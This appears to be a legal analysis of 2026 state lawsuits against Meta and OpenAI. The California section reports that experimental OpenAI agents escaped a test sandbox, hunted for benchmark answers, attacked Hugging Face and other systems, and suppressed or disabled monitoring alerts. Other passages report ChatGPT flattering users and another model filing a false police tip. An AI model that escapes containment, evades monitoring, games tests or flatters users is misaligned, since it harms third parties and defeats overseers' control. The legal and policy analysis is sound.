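Here *p* is the share of people exposed, and *RR* is how many times as common the problem is among them as among everyone else. In an invented example, 80% of teenagers are heavy users and a mental health concern is 1.33 times as common among them, so the fraction is 0.264 ÷ 1.264, or 21%. But unhappy teenagers may also turn to social media. If that explained half of the extra risk, the fraction would fall to about 12%.

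Ward adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded and drew on published studies. Meta's experts replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental harm. Biedscheid sided with the state, finding that Meta's experts had defined the relevant evidence too narrowly. He also noted that three of them did not regularly treat patients, though that has little bearing on a statistical question.

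The two sides disputed the validity of the evidence, and the state won with experts who could defend their methods under cross-examination. But Ward's figures covered social media in general, so the judge relied on other testimony to connect the harm to Meta, including from school officials who said Instagram caused them the most trouble.

### What the jury did not have to decide

The jury considered only the claims under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. Biedscheid kept most of the evidence about statewide harm for the second phase and gave the jury an instruction focused on what Meta had told teenagers. Jurors heard how the recommendation algorithms worked, but they did not have to decide whether the algorithms caused depression, whether Meta had designed them badly or what a safer version would look like. They could find deception if they concluded that Meta had misrepresented or hidden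 the risks.

They also had to count the violations. The instruction told them to estimate how many people under 18 had used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if it had. The state proposed 207,800, its figure for monthly teenage users, which at $5,000 each on two counts comes to more than $2 billion (KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026)). The jury chose 37,500, about 18% of that number:

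37,500 people × 2 counts × $5,000 = $375 million

Quartz reported that a juror said the figure was the jury's estimate of how many teenagers may have been affected. The jury deliberated for less than a day (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*).

Counting violations by person made the penalty large even for Meta. A state suing an AI developer under a similar consumer law could ask the court to count them the same way.

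### What the judge ordered and refused

On August 6, 2026, Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. The state had wanted a $3.7 billion plan, and Meta had warned that it might have to leave New Mexico if the court imposed it, according to Techyes. The judge shortened the plan from 15 years to five and reduced the sum further because other social media companies shared responsibility.

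Meta must also stop most notifications to under-18s at night and during school hours, hide "like" counts from them by default, and limit them to 90 hours a month across the two platforms. Adults may not message minors they aren't connected to, and Meta's AI chatbots may not have romantic or sexualised conversations with minors. Meta said it was surprised that people used the chatbots in ways it had not intended, but the judge wrote that it should have expected this. Courts may respond similarly to an AI developer that blames users for ignoring its instructions.

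Biedscheid refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and thought they would probably violate Section 230 and constitutional protections for speech. Narayanan had suggested that Meta could optimise for well-being or long-term value instead of engagement, but a court would need a way to check whether Meta had done so. The judge also refused to appoint an independent monitor, partly because the state wanted the monitor to choose both what to measure and what level was acceptable.

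A state that asks a court to make an AI developer "test adequately" could face the same objection. The state would do better to name the test, the model version and the required result, but writing such a request takes more expertise than proving that a statement was misleading.

A numerical target can also be hard to enforce. Meta must improve its rate of detecting new images of child sexual abuse by at least 5% over the five years. The rate depends on how many images Meta missed. Someone has to estimate that number, and the order doesn't specify how. Meta reports the rate itself, so the state may need its own expert to check it.

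Meta said it would appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeals end. The state took two years and eight months to get from complaint to final judgment, with the private firm Motley Rice as trial counsel. Torrez still considers his main statute outdated. He told News From The States that it had not changed since 1970 and that the people who wrote it had not anticipated companies of this size.

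### Florida's ten counts

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in what he called the first state-led lawsuit against the company (PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). He had opened a separate criminal investigation in April over a mass shooting at Florida State University (ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*). The table simplifies the civil claims in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

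| Count | Claim | What Florida has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practices | Substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |
| 2 | Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice, and the terms were unreasonably one-sided |
| 3 | Deceptive practices | Statements or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers |
| 4 | Unfair collection of children's data | OpenAI knew that children under 13 used ChatGPT and took their data without parental consent |
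| 5 | Negligence | OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, and this caused harm |
| 6 | Gross negligence | OpenAI consciously disregarded a serious danger |
| 7 | Defective design | ChatGPT was less safe than consumers expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits |
| 8 | Failure to warn | OpenAI gave inadequate warnings of dangers it knew or should have known about |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made false claims about teenagers' safety, and consumers relied on them |
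| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health or safety across communities |

Every count except the ninth also names Altman. The first four rely on Florida's deceptive-practices law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

Florida's evidence of deception starts with OpenAI's advertising. The company said ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of PhD-level experts. Florida contrasts such claims with studies of the chatbot's errors and tests by outsiders, including researchers who posed as teenagers and received dangerous advice. Unlike New Mexico, Florida describes no test accounts of its own, although they would take less work on a chatbot than on a social network, because an investigator doesn't have to wait for a stranger to make contact and can repeat a conversation hundreds of times.

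Many of the chat logs come from private lawsuits, including ChatGPT's conversations with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and with the man accused of the Florida State shooting. In another case, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined Brooks's logs and found that the chatbot agreed with him in 86% of their exchanges and flattered him in 91%. Such logs prove what ChatGPT wrote to one person, but not how common such replies are or what that person would have done without them.

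Florida pleads "personal knowledge" only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", meaning it believes the allegation but does not claim first-hand knowledge. Lawyers often use this wording, but here it accurately describes the evidence. The footnotes cite news articles, studies, blog posts and other people's lawsuits, but no internal OpenAI document that the state obtained itself. Some of the cited material is sworn testimony that former OpenAI insiders gave in Elon Musk's litigation against the company.

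### The allegations about safety testing

Florida's most detailed testing allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. According to the complaint, OpenAI moved up the launch to beat Google by a day and cut months of necessary testing to one week, and Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later acknowledged that its work had been "squeezed".

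Florida uses these events in several counts. In the third, it alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". To prove this, the state first needs a public statement about testing. Most of the statements it quotes are broader, such as OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission", and a court might find them too vague to be false. A specific sentence in a system card or launch announcement would be stronger evidence. The state could then compare that sentence with the test logs, the original schedule and the messages between Altman and the safety staff, and lawyers can do most of that work.

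The negligence counts are harder to prove. Florida would need experts to establish how long a careful developer would have tested such a model in 2024, and for which risks. It would also have to show that better testing would have prevented the harm. Another month of tests for catastrophic risks might have revealed nothing about how the model treats a suicidal teenager over several months of conversation.

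Florida cites OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". That admission referred to an update in late April 2025, after Raine's death and almost a year after the launch tests. The model may well have flattered users before then, but Florida would have to prove that with earlier logs or evaluations.

The complaint also alleges that at a board meeting in December 2022, Altman said a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not approved all of them. If true, the statement misled the directors rather than consumers, but it could still help the state show what Altman knew, which matters for his personal liability. The best evidence would be the directors' testimony and the meeting's records, and nobody would have to evaluate the model.

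OpenAI had answered some of these accusations before Florida sued. In 2024 it told The Washington Post that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o's safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. In the suit by Raine's parents, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. Florida's case had not gone to trial by early December 2026, so its allegations remain unproven.

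### The 42-state investigation

On June 13, 2026, less than two weeks after Florida sued, news emerged that 42 states were investigating OpenAI together. Their subpoena covers, among other subjects, deep learning models and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users. All of OpenAI's main products depend on deep learning, the technique of training large, many-layered neural networks.

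Sycophancy is a good subject for a subpoena because OpenAI has already indicated which records exist. In a May 2025 blog post about the faulty GPT-4o update, it wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and that it had no pre-release test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update anyway because other tests and user trials looked good. Investigators can ask for the testers' comments, the trial results and the names of the people who decided to release the update. "Deep learning models" is a much broader subject, and a technologist would have to narrow it.

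The lead states in such a coalition usually negotiate with the company, question witnesses and draft any settlement. Staff from other states may review documents, research the law or work with experts. The remaining states contribute little beyond their names and the threat of penalties under their own statutes. The group's size matters to the company because one settlement with all the members can end most of its legal exposure.

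The states normally sign a common-interest agreement, which lets them exchange legal analysis without giving up its confidentiality. Some state laws restrict what an office may do with subpoenaed records, so the lead states often get the company to agree that every member may see its documents. The documents can then go into one database, and the members can split the cost of searching it and of hiring experts. Pooling this work is the coalition's greatest help in AI cases, because one state's technologist can read the evaluation logs for all 42 states.

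Agreement takes time, however, and each attorney general can still sue alone or reject a settlement, as Arizona and Texas did over Google's location tracking. New Mexico also sued Meta alone, and other states can now use the testimony and internal documents made public at its trial.

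## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on November 16, 2026, is about how the company tests its experimental models, whereas Florida's was about what ChatGPT told its users. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The suit is the most direct test so far of whether a generalist enforcer can show that a developer's claims about safety testing were false. Most of the known facts come from OpenAI's own reports, and Bonta alleges that the company has withheld records that would show more.

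### The attack and OpenAI's account of it

During OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations, its agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

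CyberScoop reports that the attack was carried out by GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, which carried out most of it. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never meant to release it.

OpenAI announced the incident on July 21 and published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on August 26. In the report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, including a June 27 alert from a monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It also admitted that staff had seen misaligned behaviour by agents as early as late May without raising an alarm, according to The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report*. The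 agents had also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described agents coordinating the attack on an unauthorised message board. They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the incident.

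How OpenAI found out about the attack is unsettled. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, reports that OpenAI had already investigated internally and contacted Hugging Face, and that it learned from the exchange that its agents were responsible. The two accounts may be compatible, but the second gives OpenAI's own monitoring more credit. The timestamps of the alerts and messages would settle the matter, and a litigator can read them without understanding the hack.

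### From investigation to complaint

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see misaligned agent activity and raise no alarm |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| July | Agents attack Hugging Face for about two and a half days |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the incident |
| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |
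| Early September | Bonta opens a formal investigation |
| September 30 | Bonta's office serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena |
| November 16 | Bonta sues |

When Bonta opened the investigation, he said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes Politico's reporting. His office's announcement of the subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

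The California Attorney General's Office had already spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's plans to restructure, and in October 2025 it secured concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets, according to its *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Shopifreaks describes a binding agreement that includes an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. Investigators can therefore ask what that committee knew about the research model before July. OpenAI may answer that the committee reviews only models meant for customers, in which case the agreement has the same gap as much of SB 53.

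Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI announced the attack. Arizona sued Google 21 months after the AP reported on the company's location tracking, having used that time to question employees and obtain internal messages. California started with much more public information but, by its own account, had almost nothing from inside the company.

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. The cover page lists eight state lawyers below Bonta and no private firm, whereas Arizona, Texas and New Mexico used private firms in their large cases. The state brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

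The Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The "fraudulent" branch works much like other states' deceptive-practices laws. To decide whether a practice is unfair, courts usually weigh its harm against its benefits. The "unlawful" branch lets the state sue under the Unfair Competition Law for violations of other laws.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by giving assurances that its experimental testing took place under strict control and constant oversight, and that its research environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing real damage. The introduction to the complaint paraphrases these assurances, but their exact wording will matter a great deal. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, its admission that it missed warnings for weeks comes close to proving the promise false, whereas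 a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is closer to an opinion.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own rules by never putting in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting with models. Testers often have to switch off a model's refusals to find out what it can do, as the UK's AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra, so this second allegation is less damning than it sounds. But with those safeguards off, outsiders depend mostly on the test environment and the people watching it for protection.

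The complaint describes other attacks or unauthorised access besides the one on Hugging Face, involving databases of widely used code, informational websites and a foreign government's health records. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta also cites an October disclosure in which OpenAI said agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had promised stronger monitoring in August.

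### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for court orders to stop the practices and end the alleged nuisance, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalties could vary widely, depending on what a judge counts as a violation. The figures for agents and actions below are the state's allegations, and the number of users is invented.

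| What counts as one violation | Number | Total from both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each user misled about testing | 1 million | $5 billion |

California courts have accepted large numbers of violations in deception cases. In the attorney general's suit over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court in 2022 upheld penalties of about $302 million, based on the number of deceptive communications. A state that wants a similar penalty against OpenAI needs to show how widely the company spread its assurances about testing. Few people are likely to have read a passage about research sandboxes, so the state may find it easier to prove deception than to win a large penalty.

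The claim for profits has a similar weakness. The research model that drove the attack had no customers and earned nothing directly. To connect the model to revenue, the state would have to show that careless testing helped OpenAI release other products sooner or more cheaply. It would probably need an economist as well as an engineer to do so.

For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders matter more than most of these sums. The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta refused to order changes he considered "vague and aspirational", so California will need precise terms. OpenAI has supplied some itself by promising to restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. A court could turn the last promise into an order and have someone compare the time of each incident with the time of the alert, which would be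 much easier than checking for "adequate monitoring".

### Why SB 53 is not among the claims

The complaint's cover page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating public nuisances, not SB 53, the law California passed for frontier developers. The introduction doesn't mention SB 53 either, and neither Boone nor Xinhua lists it among the claims. Bonta does not appear to have explained the choice publicly.

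The usual explanation, that the Act did not cover the attack, is at best incomplete. The state had already said that the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the Act, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the stronger bill he vetoed in 2024. But the Act also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, and the state alleges that OpenAI did not.

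The remedies suggest a better explanation. SB 53 provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, whereas the older laws let a judge order the company to change what it does. SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect OpenAI's monitoring promise to the risk of a disaster far larger than the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI could cite that request as evidence that the Act doesn't already cover them fully.

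The state could still bring a claim later. It could argue that breaking the framework violated SB 53 and was therefore "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, or ask to amend its complaint. For now, the office responsible for enforcing the country's first frontier AI law has brought its largest AI safety case under general laws that apply equally to businesses outside AI.

### Public nuisance as a claim against an AI developer

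Public nuisance began as a way to deal with blocked roads and polluted water. In California, a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the interference with their rights must be substantial and unreasonable. States and cities have also used it to sue over products, with mixed results. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that three companies had created a nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes despite knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. But in November 2021, a judge in Orange County rejected nuisance claims against opioid makers, and Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

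New Mexico's win against Meta in August 2026 was therefore a significant success for the theory. In a complaint filed against OpenAI in June, Florida also asks a court to abate what its Attorney General's Office calls "a dangerous public nuisance". The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls that approach unusual and says it could set a precedent for regulating chatbots.

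California's claim avoids a difficulty in the product cases, where the defendant can blame the people who used the product. A paint company could argue that landlords had let the paint peel, and OpenAI can argue against Florida that users ignored its terms or got around its safeguards. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's own agents left its test environment and caused the damage without a customer's involvement, which is more like a chemical leaking from a plant than a customer misusing a product.

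Showing an injury to the public is harder. Hugging Face is one company, and the agents accessed five of its customers' datasets, which might support a private claim by Hugging Face. To make the case a public one, the state argues that a future loss of control could endanger almost anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection. It fears for power grids, hospitals and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026). Courts can act before a threatened harm occurs, but they want good evidence that it is likely. How strongly the eighty escapes point to a continuing danger depends on how serious they were and how long they lasted, which the public doesn't know.

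The word "unreasonable" also requires a judge to weigh the seriousness of the harm against the value of the defendant's conduct. OpenAI could argue that developers learn that a model is dangerous by testing its hacking ability, and that stopping these tests would leave the public less safe. Weighing those arguments is a safety judgement, the one task that SB 53's drafters removed from the law. Under the nuisance claim, a judge would have to make that judgement without any statutory limit as a guide.

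The deception claim cannot easily take its place. Laws against deception protect people who might act on a false statement, such as someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT. The people endangered by a careless test are strangers to OpenAI, and even an honest description of the testing would not have protected them.

### Who supplied the facts

| Allegation | Level of checking | Where the known facts come from |
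|---|---|---|
| OpenAI missed or ignored warnings before the attack | Records check | OpenAI's August report |
| It misled the public about oversight and secure testing | Records check | OpenAI's public statements, set against that report |
| It broke the monitoring promise in its framework | Records check, plus a test-validity check if the sides dispute "robust" | The published framework and OpenAI's report |
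| It lost control over 80 times but disclosed 27 cases | Records check | OpenAI's answers to the state and its public disclosures |
| Its test environment was flawed and exploitable | Test-validity check | OpenAI, Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood |
| Its testing endangers the public | Safety judgement | The known incidents and the state's predictions |
| It withheld information from investigators | Records check | The state's dealings with OpenAI |

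OpenAI admits the attack and the missed warnings, so both are well established. A company's own statements are generally admissible against it, so the state can use the August report in court. The remaining disputes are mostly about what OpenAI knew, what it had promised, and whether its testing was reasonable. California makes all its factual allegations "based on information and belief", as Florida did for everything except public statements.

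No expert for the state has appeared in public, which is normal this early in a case. The complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but that warning is about the speed of AI progress in general. It doesn't show that any employee told the state how this test environment worked.

The state's own investigation clearly contributed to only one allegation, the one about 80 incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such cases. Headwaters Wire notes that the press release gives the number as "at least 80". OpenAI's own wording is not public, so "lost control" may be the state's summary.

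Ordinary investigators can find the facts that determine whether the gap is deceptive. OpenAI misled people if it presented the 27 cases as the complete list, but it may not have if it said it was publishing the most serious ones. Investigators would also need the company's definition of an incident and the date it classified each one. A single incident may have affected several organisations, which could explain why OpenAI had notified as many as 100 of them about misaligned activity.

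### The dispute over the subpoena

The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the subpoena. It says the company handed over some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, but refused to give details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

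Both descriptions could be partly right. The state sued 47 days after serving the subpoena, and companies often take longer than that to negotiate which files to search and produce documents in batches. OpenAI might count its meetings with officials, its published reports and its admission of more than 80 incidents as cooperation. Some of its redactions may also have been legitimate, such as those covering legal advice or details that would help an attacker.

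The external communications that the state says it received are still a poor basis for a records check. OpenAI had already exchanged those messages with outsiders, and the most damaging messages in the privacy and child-safety cases were internal. The access OpenAI gave METR and Redwood also counts against it. Their researchers could study the agents' behaviour and reasoning within weeks of the attack, so at least some of the relevant records existed in a form outsiders could use. However, OpenAI chose those researchers and could redact their report, terms that an enforcer with a subpoena would not offer.

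An attorney general needs a court order to enforce a subpoena. If a company refuses to comply, the office can ask a California superior court for one. The judge decides only whether the office has authority to investigate the subject, whether its demands are specific enough and whether the records are reasonably relevant, not whether the company broke the law. If the company disobeys the order, the court can punish it for contempt. But a determined company can appeal and draw the process out for months.

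The lawsuit gave Bonta a second way to get the records. Both sides must answer each other's requests for documents, usually within 30 days, and the state can question OpenAI's employees under oath. If OpenAI withholds a document because it contains legal advice, it must identify the document and explain why. A protective order can keep trade secrets and security details out of public view, which weakens any argument that the files are too sensitive to share. If a company defies orders to produce evidence, a judge can fine it, treat disputed facts as proved or, in extreme cases, enter judgment against it.

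The drawback of suing is that the state had to choose its claims before it saw the evidence. OpenAI can now demand records and testimony from the state, and its lawyers know which allegations rest on press reports. A petition to enforce the subpoena would have been narrower and might have produced the incident list sooner. But Bonta describes a continuing danger, and if the state had first spent months arguing about documents, a judge later asked to stop dangerous testing would want to know why.

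Precise requests would help with either route. The June 27 alert should have left a record of who received it and what they did. Investigators could ask for that record, staff messages about the late-May behaviour, the approval to run the July tests, and drafts of OpenAI's public assurances about oversight. None of these requires understanding how the agents broke in. The agents' own logs would be harder to use. The attack included 17,600 recorded actions, so the logs would contain far more text than a few lawyers could read, and someone would have to distinguish the parts that show a decision from those that show routine computing.

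The office can also get evidence elsewhere. Hugging Face has its own logs, METR and Redwood have their notes, and other affected organisations have whatever OpenAI sent them. Other enforcers are also seeking information. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes Bonta's office as the latest to send a subpoena, and two weeks later the FTC demanded documents about security incidents.

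### What counts as adequate containment

If the records show that OpenAI broke a clear promise, the state can win the deception claim without establishing how a developer should contain a dangerous model. For the unfairness and nuisance claims, an expert would probably have to explain what a careful developer would have done in the summer of 2026 with a model this capable, how OpenAI's precautions fell short, and whether better ones would have prevented the attack or reduced the damage.

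No law or generally accepted standard specifies what a careful developer would have done. Bonta said the law is simple "whether it's a car or a toy", but cars and toys have to meet detailed federal safety standards. The state's expert would have to put a standard together from other material. OpenAI's framework is the obvious place to start, since the company can hardly call its own rules unreasonable. The expert could also apply the methods that computer-security specialists have long used to isolate dangerous software, though OpenAI would reply that ordinary malware does not look for new ways out.

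Industry practice helps OpenAI more than the state. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them. If most developers do this, OpenAI can say its precautions were normal. That is a respectable defence, but courts have long refused to treat it as complete, because a whole industry can be careless. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tugs at the time had none.

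Showing that better precautions would have helped may be easier. The agents took 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. At that rate, they would take fewer than 150 actions in 30 minutes, less than 1% of the total. If OpenAI had already had the alerts it later promised, and someone had stopped the agents as soon as the first one arrived, the attack might have been minor. But the agents may not have worked at a steady pace, the worst damage can come early, and an alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as OpenAI's experience in June shows.

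California's rules of evidence also limit this argument. A plaintiff generally can't use precautions a defendant adopted after an accident to prove that the defendant was at fault, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. The state's expert would have to use earlier knowledge and practice, rather than OpenAI's promise to introduce faster alerts, to show that such alerts were a reasonable precaution in July.

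The most thorough check would be to rebuild the July test environment, run the same models in it many times and count how often they got out. That would require the original models, an accurate copy of the environment and much better isolation than OpenAI had. Few people outside the leading laboratories could do it safely. The results would still be open to dispute, because OpenAI could say that the copy differed from the original, and a model might behave differently when run again.

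Before paying for any of this, the state could ask a simpler question, which is whether OpenAI ever tested that its environment could hold a model with these abilities. If it did, the results should show what the company knew. If it didn't, the state could argue that OpenAI had no basis for telling the public that its testing was secure. California law lets prosecutors demand evidence for factual advertising claims, though OpenAI would deny that its descriptions of research sandboxes were advertisements. Showing that OpenAI ran no tests would help the state nearly as much as a lack of tests helped the FTC against IntelliVision, and a lawyer could establish this with one well-drafted request.

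If the case reaches trial, a judge will probably decide all of this without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the government sues under the Unfair Competition Law for penalties and an injunction. A judge has more time than a jury to learn the technical background and must explain the decision in writing. California would also lack New Mexico's advantage of a jury, which could respond to a company's emails without having to explain what the company should have done instead.

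### Is California singling out OpenAI?

Pusateri also told Boone that the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading laboratories have recognised. There is evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Four days before Bonta's suit, a group of non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that Claude got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

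Bonta has also paid attention to other companies. In late September he said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). An office with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first, and a two-and-a-half-day attack involving hundreds of agents is a sensible choice. Defendants can rarely defend themselves by showing that others broke the law too, unless the enforcer chose its target for an improper reason.

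OpenAI's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the remedy. If a court ordered only OpenAI to slow down or isolate its tests, rivals with similar problems could carry on as before. The non-profits' suit covers more companies, but unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties. A rule for all developers would have to come from the legislature or from a series of cases like this one.

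Boone reports that at least eight states had sued OpenAI by mid-November over harm to ChatGPT's users. Those suits raise different technical questions, but testimony about who made safety decisions at the company could be useful in all of them.

### The case in early December

Bonta repeated his accusations in his November 22 newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no court had ruled on any of the claims, and OpenAI does not appear to have filed an answer. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's response was not due until mid-December at the earliest. Lawyers have published little detailed analysis of the claims so far.

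OpenAI will most likely respond first with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss claims that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The nuisance claim is the most vulnerable to dismissal, because the judge could decide that a break-in at one company did not interfere with a right the public shares. The deception claim is more likely to survive if the full complaint quotes specific assurances that OpenAI's report contradicts. A demurrer doesn't automatically stop the exchange of evidence, so the state can ask for the list of more than 80 incidents before the judge rules.

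## Outside experts, auditors and insiders

If California's suit against OpenAI reaches trial, the state will need a witness to explain to the judge how a careful developer contains a dangerous model, because its lawyers cannot testify to that. An attorney general can hire a specialist, use the work of an organization that already tests models, or find people inside the company who will talk.

### Expert witnesses

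An ordinary witness describes what they saw, while an expert may also give an opinion if the judge admits it. Under the federal rule, the side offering the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other specialists have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. Many state courts apply similar tests. California judges exclude speculative opinions and require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among specialists.

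Courts would readily admit some AI evidence. An expert who sent a model 3,000 dangerous requests and counted the refusals could state the margin of error and let the other side repeat the test. An expert on how long GPT-5.6 Sol can work alone would have a harder time, because METR did not consider its own estimates robust. The same rules apply to a developer's experts, but excluding both sides' evidence hurts the state more because the state has the burden of proof. A judge deciding the case without a jury, as is likely in California's suit, may admit a doubtful opinion and give it little weight.

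The cost of specialists adds up quickly. Arizona named five in its case against Google. If five specialists each worked 300 hours at $750 an hour, the middle of the range California expects to pay for computer science experts, the bill would be $1,125,000, equal to four and a half years of the consultant money in the SB 53 budget.

A state may find it easier to raise money than to find qualified experts. Most people who design frontier evaluations work for a developer. Former employees may own shares in one, and many academics rely on developers for research funding or free use of models. The other side will ask about these ties in front of the judge, though they don't bar anyone from testifying. A developer can also hire well-known specialists as consultants before any suit, which usually keeps them from working for the state.

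Confidentiality agreements shrink the pool further. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Such an agreement generally can't prevent someone from answering a subpoena, but it can make a former employee reluctant to take a paid role advising the state.

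A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, usually at the parties' expense. That would help when the two sides' specialists disagree about a test, but the judge would have to find someone neutral in the same small field.

### Law firms paid from the recovery

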